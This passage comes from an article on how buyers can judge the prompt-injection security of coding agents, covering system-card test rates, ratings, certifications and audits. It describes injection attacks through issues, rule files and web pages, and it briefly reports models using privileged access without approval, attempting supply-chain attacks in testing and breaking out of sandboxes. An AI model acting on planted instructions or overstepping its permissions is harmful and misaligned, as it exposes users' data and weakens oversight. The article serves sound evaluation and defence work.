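| Limits on output | Agent's proposals and the public repository | The agent can make only declared kinds of change, up to a set number | It can apply a wrong label |
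| Check by a second model | Agent's proposals and the public repository | The check catches some measured share of bad output | An attack may mislead the second model too |
| Logs | None | Maintainers can reconstruct what happened | The harm has already happened |

Most of these claims do not depend on whether the model follows a planted instruction, and one counterexample would disprove any of them. The second model's maker, however, can support only a claim about a success rate.

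Filtering text by author also conflicts with the agent's job. In public repositories, GitHub by default admits only text from owners, members and collaborators, so a triage agent with that setting would miss most customers' issues. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests a looser setting for triage, which excludes first-time accounts but admits regular contributors. An attacker would then need an account with some history, but so would a customer reporting a bug for the first time.

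Two published attacks on issue agents show where such a table can go wrong. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes one in which the agent could read private repositories and post public comments, so read-only access to those repositories was enough to leak their contents. In the other, on the coding agent Cline, the triage job did not hold the keys for publishing releases, but Willison explains that it shared a cache with jobs that did. A threat model of the triage job alone would have missed the shared cache. Wang and colleagues exclude cache attacks that don't involve an agent, which is reasonable for a study of agents, but a project's own audit would need to cover them.

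### How scope decides the result

Researchers' choices of scope affect results as much as vendors' do. Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from four providers and found every provider vulnerable to at least one severe attack. They tested only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval because, they argue, withholding approval blocks the service along with the attack, and granting it restores the exposure. This is fair, but a project that approves each run can't use the result as a measure of its own risk.

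The evaluators also changed the trigger in Google's Gemini workflow so that pull requests from outsiders would run with access to the repository's secrets. The other workflows kept their published settings. A buyer comparing the four providers would need to know that the Gemini result applies to a riskier setup than the one Google supplied.

No test can cover everything, so vendors have to exclude some things too. Three common assumptions deserve more scrutiny because they can exclude most realistic attacks.

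**The developer trusts the repository.** The vendor argues that anyone who downloads a project and runs its tests is already running a stranger's code, with or without an agent. Some editors ask whether the developer trusts a folder before running anything in it automatically, and a vendor can argue that it should not be held responsible if the developer decides wrongly.

The argument for assuming a trusted repository is much weaker for text than for code. A README that is harmless to a person can be dangerous once an agent reads it, and developers often open a repository to decide whether to trust it. Isbarov and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used invisible characters to hide instructions in rule files from human reviewers. They also cite AIShellJack, a set of 314 attacks through rule files, with success rates of up to 84% against Copilot and Cursor. (They give the 84% as the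 success rate for running malicious commands, but Maloyan and Namiot give it as the rate for stealing data, so the original is worth checking before quoting the figure.) A vendor that assumes the repository is trusted excludes all such attacks from its threat model.

**The user reads every approval prompt.** The person who set the task is often the best judge of whether a command belongs to it, and can catch attacks that no filter recognises. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) partly accept this in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, which compares seven tools that connect models to MCP servers and makes human approval one of the conditions for a low-risk rating.

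User approval can fail in practice because users get fatigued or because the interface may cut off the part of the text that contains the attack. Maloyan and Namiot describe another cause, a since-patched flaw in Copilot that let planted text turn off the approval prompts.

Huang and colleagues rate Claude Code as low to medium risk partly because the user sees commands before they run, and Maloyan and Namiot rate it as low risk partly because confirmation is mandatory. Neither rating applies to auto mode, Claude Code's current default in the terminal, which may be safer or less safe.

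**The optional protections are on.** Vendors have good reasons to make some protections optional. GitHub notes that many coding agents are built to run with full access to the machine and break when simply put in a container. Some users also need far more protection than others. For example, a proposal from the Apache Software Foundation describes an opt-in setup for projects whose agents handle undisclosed vulnerabilities. Its four layers include a sandbox and tool-permission rules.

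An option protects only the customers who turn it on, however, and sometimes the task rules it out. In the labelling example from Wang and colleagues, the action had a setting to restrict who could start the agent, but the maintainers opened it to everyone because the agent's job was to sort issues filed by strangers. A test with that restriction on would describe an agent that could not do the job. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing both the default settings and the strictest settings that still allow the task, and publishing both results with the full list of settings. The difference between the results would show customers how much protection depends on changing the defaults.

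## What vendors publish about their own agents

A buyer who wants to know which settings a vendor tested, and against what kind of attacker, usually has several documents to check. A product security page describes the agent's permissions, sandbox and defaults. The vendor can change the page at any time, so a buyer who relies on it should keep a dated copy. A security whitepaper describes the design in more detail, typically without test results. A trust portal is a website where a company keeps its certificates and SOC 2 report, and most of the material there concerns the company more than the agent.

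System cards are the most useful of these documents for judging an agent because they are often the only ones that include attack success rates. But developers publish them when they release a model, so the figures may not describe the product a buyer installs.

### Injection tests in the newest system cards

Anthropic released its newest Claude models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It still recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, so the Opus 5.5 card probably matters most to Claude Code users. For Codex, the relevant card is the one for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

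OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of indirect prompt injection. OpenAI ran one itself with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra may partly have learned to resist that attacker. For its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to give harmful help), OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but the card does not say it did the same for the injection test.

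The other test used 1,810 attacks from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools. The attackers' goals included stealing or destroying data and taking over the system. OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra's release, so people who tuned their attacks against Astra might do better.

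OpenAI ran the Gray Swan test on a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", a version of the model with protections switched on, but does not say whether that version ran inside Codex. It also reports a single figure for coding, computer use and other tool use combined. A buyer therefore can't tell how often the attacks on coding succeeded, let alone how often they would succeed against Codex as shipped.

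The 99.79% and the 8.5% are closer than they look, because the first is an average over single queries and the second allows 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the Gray Swan result of 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, which OpenAI could have described as 99.4% resistance. The 8.5% is more useful for a public repository, where a stranger can open 15 issues in an afternoon.

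Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. These tests are closer to the product than a test of the bare model, but customers get more protection than the tested version had. In the executive summary, Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. The summary gives no rates, so the comparison is reassuring only to a buyer who knows how well Opus 5 did. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

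Another of Anthropic's cards has a more useful layout. It separates coding from computer use, covers adaptive attackers, and includes a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for attacks that work. Separating the two uses can matter a great deal, because a single average can hide a large difference between them. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

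OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5-Codex, an older coding model, is more specific to the product in one respect, because it includes an injection test that OpenAI built for the Codex environment. The model ignored 98% of the attacks. The card's example attacks are mild, however. One type is meant to make the agent abandon its task, and another to make it print a set phrase as its final answer. A buyer worried about stolen credentials would want a test in which the attacker tries to steal them.

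| Model and date of card | Setting | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Codex environment | Share of attacks ignored | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | Attack success in 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Attack success by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
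| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average resistance per query | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan's attacks on coding, computer use and tool use, with safeguards | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

No two rows with different models measure the same thing, so the table can't show whether Claude Code or Codex is harder to hijack.

### Agents built on another company's model

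Many vendors of coding agents don't make the underlying model. GitHub's Copilot, for example, runs largely on models from other companies. GitHub's threat model for Agentic Workflows helps a buyer work out what a hijacked agent could reach. To find out how likely a hijack is, the buyer may have to consult those companies' model cards, which report tests run in a different harness or in none.

The software around a model can noticeably change its test results. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests from users better with the safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat product than through the bare programming interface, which other companies build on. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, Anthropic recommends that those companies add comparable safeguards. The tests don't show how large the difference is for injection, but a vendor who quotes Anthropic's card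 should at least be able to say which safeguards it has added.

The *Further Details* page of the AI Agent Index, an academic survey of agents, describes a wider problem of fragmented accountability. The model maker, the company that builds the agent and the customer who deploys it each control part of the system, and none is clearly responsible for all of it. A buyer can partly address this by asking the agent's vendor for a prompt injection test of the finished product with each model the vendor offers.

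### How many vendors disclose anything

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more than most vendors do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, covering subjects such as its tools, approval rules, sandbox and outside testing. Seven experts each filled in particular fields for all the agents, and at least one other annotator checked every entry. The annotators used only public information and ran no experiments on the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and only four of the 30 with substantive comments.

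Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 agents and found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, vendors had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

These counts cover only what companies disclosed, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" in their data where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something did not exist. A vendor might keep results private because the details would help attackers or because the results are bad, and outsiders can't tell which. A buyer can ask to see unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement, and a refusal is more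 informative than the absence of published results.

The index is also less informative about coding agents than its size suggests. Staufer and colleagues left out products that only do coding, such as GitHub Copilot, but included Claude Code because people can also use it for general tasks. They recorded features of the agent, not the underlying model, so a vendor that relied entirely on its model supplier's system card got no credit for that card.

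Some vendors' disclosure has improved since the end of 2025. OpenAI's card for Astra includes the Gray Swan results, and three outside bodies (the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR) tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the few companies that published evaluations of their agents, so their newer cards are not evidence that other vendors' disclosure has improved.

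### The AI Risk Quadrant

A buyer who finds little in a vendor's documents may turn to a ranking. The best-known one for agents is probably security company Adversa AI's AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ). Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents in ten classes and placed 11% in the top group, "Fortified Leaders". Adversa AI's press release, *AIRQ* (2026), calls it the first independent security rating of AI agents. SecurityWeek's headline, *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*, describes the agents as "tested".

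Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes how agents are scored from public documents and mentions no live tests. An automated pipeline of AI systems collects the documents about each agent, builds a profile from them and calculates the AIRQ scores. Other AI reviewers check the scores against the documents, and people review whatever the pipeline flags and approve the final list. The documents include vulnerability records and published research, so other people's tests do affect the scores. Adversa AI may well be independent of the vendors it rates, but much of the material it assesses comes from them.

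When sources conflict, Adversa AI ranks vendors' documentation and official vulnerability registries above independent security labs. It scores by the higher-ranked source and notes the discrepancy. If a lab has shown that a documented control fails, a buyer would probably want the opposite order. The method partly corrects for this by giving a control that only the vendor has documented at most 2 of 3 points, and by counting a published attack on a specific agent against that agent.

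Each agent gets a score for attack surface (how easily someone can compromise it), blast radius (how much damage would follow) and defence. A Fortified Leader scores at least 5 of 10 for attack surface and 7 of 15 for defence. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* presents the Fortified Leaders as the agents that pass, but another 33% also score at least 7 for defence and miss that group only because their attack surface is smaller. So 44% of the agents meet the standard for defence, and a buyer who mostly wants safety might prefer the 33% with the smaller attack surface.

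The overall AIRQ score is also easy to misread. The formula is B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5), where A is attack surface, B is blast radius and D is defence. When D is 7, the score equals B. Two agents with a defence score of 7 and blast radius scores of 8 and 3 therefore get overall scores of 8 and 3, which Adversa AI's suggested bands label "minimal risk" and "high risk". The agent that could do far more damage gets the better label. Adversa AI explains that the score measures how much capability an agent's defences can support, but few people would guess that from the word "risk".

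Neelou and colleagues plausibly place coding agents among the two worst classes for both attack surface and defence. Autonomous coding tools average 8.1 for attack surface and interactive copilots 5.6, which fits how much each can do without a person. The finer rankings deserve less weight, since Adversa AI accepts that two raters could score the same agent differently. Published attacks also lower an agent's rating, so a product that researchers have studied closely can look worse than one nobody has examined. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers about this and advise them to treat an agent with a clean record as unexamined.

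They found that only 17% of the defence points they awarded were supported by published research, code that anyone can inspect, or documented compliance. The other 83% rested on weaker evidence, such as the vendor's own description. The defences may still work, but buyers have little evidence with which to check them.

### The case for vendors' own evidence

Vendors can run tests that nobody else can. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and flagged misbehaviour in the results. Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. An outside evaluator would have had to invent tasks, which tend to be tidier than real ones. The simulation is limited evidence for a buyer because OpenAI's engineers are not typical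 customers and the comparison does not measure resistance to an outside attacker. It is still probably a better guide to everyday accidents than any test an outsider could build.

Some vendors also publish unfavorable results about their own models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models it compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI discloses that Astra may be harder for the company's monitors to supervise than its predecessor.

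This candour makes the cards more believable, but publishing a poor result on one question doesn't guarantee that a good result on another is reliable. A low refusal rate mainly endangers the people a malicious user might attack. Most buyers want to know whether a stranger can turn the agent against an honest user, and they can learn very little about that from the refusal rate.

The vendor also chooses the tests and can change them. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum. This is reasonable, since a test that every model passes is no longer informative, but it makes progress harder to follow from one card to the next. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across cards. But better tests would not solve every problem. Stated suspicion of being evaluated was more common in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model, and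 Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Vendors usually publish a system card with the model, when they have already decided to ship and few outsiders have been able to test it. OpenAI made six logged changes to the Astra card in its first four weeks. One corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation, and another added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Other vendors should also log their changes publicly, but a buyer who read the card on launch day would have missed the warning.

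OpenAI also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from those it published at launch. A buyer who quotes a result from a card therefore needs to record the card's date as well as the model's name.

Many buyers will read only the launch announcement, where the vendor has the most freedom to choose which findings to include. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's announcement presented Astra as much better behaved than its predecessor and left out less favourable findings from independent evaluators. OpenAI had included those findings in the system card.

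## Certificates and audits that vendors commission

A vendor that can't persuade a buyer with its own test results can pay an outside body to examine its agent. For example, it can seek a certificate under AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Lovable obtained one in July 2026 and Cursor in August. Both companies describe the process as independent, but these are commissioned evaluations because the vendor chooses its auditor.

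Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had launched publicly with $15 million in seed funding to build the insurance, audits and certification that businesses need before they adopt agents. Its investors include a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Cursor. Nothing suggests that this has influenced a certificate, but auditors are normally expected to disclose such ties.

### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

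The standard's 51 requirements fall under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Lovable, the evidence for each requirement consists of written policies, technical implementation, working procedures and quarterly attacks by outside testers. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that some controls under safety and society depend on judgement, and that a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. A buyer should therefore ask which requirements AIUC tested.

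The first step is to decide what the audit will cover. The audit firm Schellman, in an account that the Cloud Security Alliance also published, recommends that a company with several agents start with the riskiest, such as the one that acts with the least supervision or has access to the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff then collect policies and technical documents, look for gaps and help the company close them before the tests and the audit. The whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

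Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. AIUC's tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. Another audit firm, Sensiba (2026), says that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, which would go well beyond a typical SOC 2 examination.

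To keep the certificate, a vendor has to undergo new tests at least every quarter and a full audit every year. This is an advantage over an annual penetration test. AIUC also updates the standard quarterly, so two vendors with the same certificate may have met different requirements. A buyer comparing them needs to know which version each one passed.

Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the buyer should also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, writes that Cursor must "be tested" each quarter but doesn't explain what result would make it lose the certificate.

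AIUC also connects the certificate to insurance. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that insurance arranged through Lloyd's of London covers a certified agent's customers if the agent fails in a way that AIUC-1 should have ruled out. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the first such policy covered voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Neither Lovable nor Cursor mentions insurance in its certificate announcement, so a customer of either company should ask to see a policy before counting on one. The limit and the exclusions matter most. For example, a policy that excludes losses from prompt injection would be of little use to a company worried mainly about hijacked agents.

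### The Lovable and Cursor certificates

On July 22, 2026, Lovable announced its AIUC-1 certificate, which it described as the first for a coding agent platform. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, writes that an accredited auditor reviewed 75 agent risks and 51 requirements. Lovable's main announcement doesn't name the auditor or give the number of tests, the product version or any results. For how Lovable meets each requirement, it refers readers to the whitepaper on the standard. Lovable introduced that whitepaper before the audit, so unless Lovable has revised it since, it contains the vendor's description of its controls and no findings by the auditor.

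Lovable's certificate covers the agent but not the applications it builds. Using Lovable to build a booking site does not make the site certified, even though the standard has requirements on secure code. The Next Web describes a separate feature that gives each published application a security page, with information such as vulnerability checks and database authorisation reviews, which Lovable's software reads directly from the application. People who book through the site may well find that page more useful than the certificate.

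Cursor has published more about its tests. The testers examined how the agent responds to attacks and whether it takes destructive actions, such as deleting data. The table separates what Moras reports publicly from what a buyer would still need to find out.

| Subject | What Cursor's public post contains | What a buyer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "Key agent surfaces", including the editor and cloud agents | The exact versions, and any parts left out |
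| Settings | A "representative enterprise configuration" with rules, hooks and Auto-review | The full list of settings, and results with the defaults |
| Model | Mentions safeguards in the model | Which models the testers used |
| Amount of testing | Two rounds and several thousand scenarios | Attempts per scenario, and whether the testers adapted their attacks |
| Result | Cursor passed, with its safeguards "holding" | The pass mark, the success rate of each type of attack, and the failures |
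| Controls | Schellman reviewed documents and checked how Cursor carries out its policies | Any exceptions that Schellman found |

Cursor offers the certification report, including the scope and detailed test results, through its trust portal. The report may contain some or all of the entries in the last column. A large customer's security team can read and judge the report, so the certificate is considerably more useful to them than to someone who sees only the announcement.

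The settings probably matter most. An organisation can configure controls called rules and hooks, and Auto-review evaluates risky commands before they run. A bank that has set these up carefully may have an agent much like the one tested, but a freelancer who installed Cursor yesterday may not, and the public post includes no result for that case.

"Several thousand scenarios" is also less informative than it looks. If testers tried 3,000 attacks once each and none worked, they could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 0.1%, provided that future attacks resemble those in the test. But real attackers search for an attack that works, which may not be among those tested, and then use it repeatedly. Cursor also does not claim that every attack failed, and an agent could pass without stopping them all if the standard allows some attacks to succeed.

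The two rounds of testing are ambiguous for a similar reason. If Cursor fixed weaknesses after the first round, the testers needed to use new attacks in the second for its results to be good evidence that the fixes worked. The post doesn't mention whether they did.

Other certificate holders report very different numbers. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, says it went through more than 2,000 scenarios. KPMG has since obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its own AI products, after more than 900 tests. CFO Dive reports that those tests included prompt injection and that, according to KPMG, they revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. This is slightly more specific than "passed", since it leaves open whether there were minor ones. However, aIQ Capture isn't a coding agent. The only makers of coding agents that KPMG names among the certificate holders are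 Lovable and Cursor.

### Who checks the certifier

Zeltser mainly criticises how AIUC-1 is organised. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor can choose what the term covers and which of its products to submit. The vendor also decides which tools, data flows and settings are in scope. In the worst case, a vendor could certify an agent that reads one repository in a sandbox, then sell an agent with the same name that can reach the customer's cloud account. Zeltser advises buyers to look in the report for the specific tools, model versions and data flows, and to assume that a vague scope does not cover what they will use.

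Zeltser is more worried about AIUC's own position. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC also helps vendors close gaps, which creates another conflict that Zeltser does not list. If AIUC advises a vendor on a safeguard and then tests it, a failed test reflects badly on AIUC's own advice.

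AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. The Next Web considers this more concrete accountability than a voluntary code of conduct, since somebody has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. The argument is good, and no SOC 2 auditor takes on a comparable risk simply by signing a report.

Whether AIUC gains financially from being strict depends on the amounts involved. As an invented example, suppose that AIUC would earn $100,000 from a vendor over the life of its certificate, and that passing a weak agent would add one percentage point to the chance of a $5 million claim. The expected loss would be $50,000, so being lenient would still be profitable. If the possible claim were $20 million, the expected loss would be $200,000, and AIUC would be better off being strict. The real amounts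 would depend on the policies and on how much of each loss AIUC bears, which is uncertain when the insurance comes through Lloyd's.

Insurance also gives AIUC a reason to care only about losses that lead to claims. If a hijacked agent leaks a password and a thief uses it six months later, the company may never trace the theft to the agent. A customer outside the policy, or a stranger who installs a library that the agent altered, may have no claim. An insurer can also price predictable losses into the premium, so it doesn't need the agent to be very secure if it can roughly estimate the risk.

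The audit firms provide a second check, but AIUC accredits them itself. This is easy to miss because Cursor introduces Schellman as the first firm accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body, to certify companies under ISO 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so the accreditation doesn't apply to Schellman's work on AIUC-1. AIUC does check its auditors, and it observed Sensiba's audit of Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service, before fully accrediting the firm. Observing an audit is a reasonable test of a firm's competence, but it can't show whether AIUC's own tests are any good.

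Auditors also have a commercial interest in the scheme. In Schellman's announcement, an AIUC co-founder promotes the partnership as making certification "faster and more efficient". A faster audit isn't necessarily worse, since much of the work is paperwork, but Zeltser blames promises of speed for part of the damage to SOC 2's reputation. Schellman's chief executive also praises UiPath in UiPath's own press release. In the same release, UiPath describes itself as a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1, so the certified company helped shape the standard, as Lovable did for coding agents.

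Companies that help write a standard may know the technical problems best. AIUC also consults security leaders at companies that buy agents, and buyers have little reason to want an easy standard. The number of these advisers has grown from more than 60 in Schellman's February announcement to more than 250 in KPMG's, but a group that large may have very little say over an individual test.

Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs SOC 2, has partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partnership partly answers Zeltser's objection that AIUC-1 is a standard only on AIUC's own authority. It would do much less to change the incentives,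 because vendors also choose their SOC 2 auditors.

A certificate is still worth asking for. Many vendors publish no safety results for their agents, and a vendor with AIUC-1 has at least let outsiders attack its product. Zeltser thinks a buyer should treat the report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he doesn't think the certificate can replace reading the report.

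### What a published audit adds

Perplexity also commissioned an audit of its Comet browser from Trail of Bits, which tested the browser in April 2025 and published its account in February 2026. The account has several gaps, but outsiders can learn from it how the product failed, information that no certificate provides.

Trail of Bits divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's machine, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools could fetch pages, control the browser and search the user's history, so data could pass between the zones through them. The testers looked for ways a hostile web page could make the assistant move data this way.

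The testers identified four techniques, in which a page could present its instructions as help with summarising, a security check, a message from the system, or a request from the user. Several worked better in combination. They used these techniques to build five attacks, and each one got private emails out of the user's Gmail account.

The Trail of Bits post names the entry point, the user's action and the data that the attacker obtained, so another tester can use this information without trusting Trail of Bits. A company with a similar browser can try all four techniques on its own product and see whether it does better. Cursor's statement that its safeguards held doesn't include comparable details that a competitor or researcher could test.

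Comet is a browser agent, however, so the audit is not evidence about any coding agent. An attacker could use the same techniques in an issue or a README, but the most valuable thing a coding agent can reach may be a key for publishing software rather than an inbox. Trail of Bits warns of similar attacks only for agents with access to logged-in sessions and browser controls. A comparable audit of a coding agent would have to map at least the developer's machine, the vendor's servers, the repository host and any MCP servers, and trace the credentials that pass between them.

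Publication doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Perplexity benefits from appearing open about problems it found before launch, and the post quotes its security lead as saying that Trail of Bits helped to "identify and close these gaps". The post contains no retest to confirm that the gaps were closed. Clients may also be less willing to allow publication of an embarrassing report, so public audits are probably not a fair sample of all audits.

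The certificate and the published audit have almost opposite weaknesses for a buyer. AIUC-1 covers many risks and requires regular retests, but the public learns little beyond the fact that the product passed. The Comet post explains a few failures in detail but doesn't show how the assistant handled everything else. A vendor could reasonably commission both and publish the failures from the certification tests after fixing them.

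### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for comparing such evaluations. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on what the auditor can see, how long the work lasts and how much the auditor must take on trust. The researchers designed the levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems, so the levels only loosely fit a coding agent built on another company's model. At least two of the researchers work for AIUC.

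| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence in the conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Limited | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Moderate | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
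| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any area of concern | High | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself, or several parties acting together |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, plus checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Very high, even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that an AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on the company's statements, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model under test is the one customers receive. Both steps would help buyers of coding agents. An outsider who repeated OpenAI's or Anthropic's injection tests could confirm the published rates, and checking the deployed model would show whether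 those rates apply to the product.

Only AAL-1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues published the paper in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work as one of the first AAL-1 audits. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A startup with a new coding agent is unlikely to pay that, even if it takes security seriously.

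An AIUC-1 certificate would probably fall near AAL-1, because the process takes weeks, the testers attack a finished product, and the vendor defines the scope. It may exceed AAL-1 in some respects, since quarterly tests provide a little of the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want, and the review of production code and logs that Sensiba describes is direct evidence. But a vendor that uses another company's model may not be able to give the testers different versions of it or switch off its safety filters. The public announcements by Lovable and Cursor also don't show that anyone checked that customers run the tested configuration, which AAL-2 would require.

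The Comet audit is also closest to AAL-1, but it is narrower, because Trail of Bits describes attacking the product and doesn't describe any review of Perplexity's management. A buyer who wants to know whether a web page can steal email still learns more from the audit's five working attacks than from a management review.

The scale is more useful for favourable conclusions, because when an auditor finds nothing in three weeks, it matters a great deal what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an honest AAL-1 conclusion that, unlike "certified secure", states how long the evaluation lasted, what type of access the auditor had and the kind of harm for which the auditor found no evidence.

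They also want an audit to expire when its assumptions stop being true. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks if, for example, the company adds a tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users to a different model. They call this configuration drift. Quarterly tests limit how long such a change can go unnoticed, but a model introduced the day after a test could go untested for almost three months. A better certificate would list the changes that suspend it. For a coding agent, these might include a new default permission mode, a new model or a change to the sandbox.

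### Audits of companies

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing a developer as a whole, because a safe product can distract from a dangerous one elsewhere in the company. An audit of a single, well-protected public agent would miss any internal version with far broader permissions. It would also miss any weakness in the developer's defenses against theft of the model itself, and a thief could use the model without any of the public safeguards.

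Governments also focus mainly on developers. Brundage and colleagues compare the risks covered by their proposal with those covered by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They find that all three fully cover information security, but the two state laws only partly cover systems that behave in ways nobody intended. An example of such behavior would be a coding agent deleting a database without any attacker involved.

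Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies, provide for outside audits of frontier developers. These audits also assess companies rather than a particular release of an agent. They could help a buyer indirectly, for example by revealing that a developer ignores its own rules on when to ship a product. But if a developer passed an audit in June and released a coding agent with looser default permissions in July, the buyer would need a test of the July release, even if the auditor's conclusion about the company were still correct.

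## Red-team tests of whether an agent can be hijacked

Testing whether outsiders can hijack a particular release of a coding agent requires red-teaming, which means attacking that release and counting how often the attacks succeed. The prompt-injection figures in system cards come from these tests. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because attacks on the same model can succeed 1% of the time or less in one test and over 60% of the time in another.

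### How a test is built

The tester starts with a legitimate task, such as fixing a bug in a small project built for the test. They then plant an instruction where an attacker could plausibly write one, such as in an issue or a comment in a dependency. The attacker's goal has to be specific enough for a program to check, such as sending the contents of a certain file off the machine.

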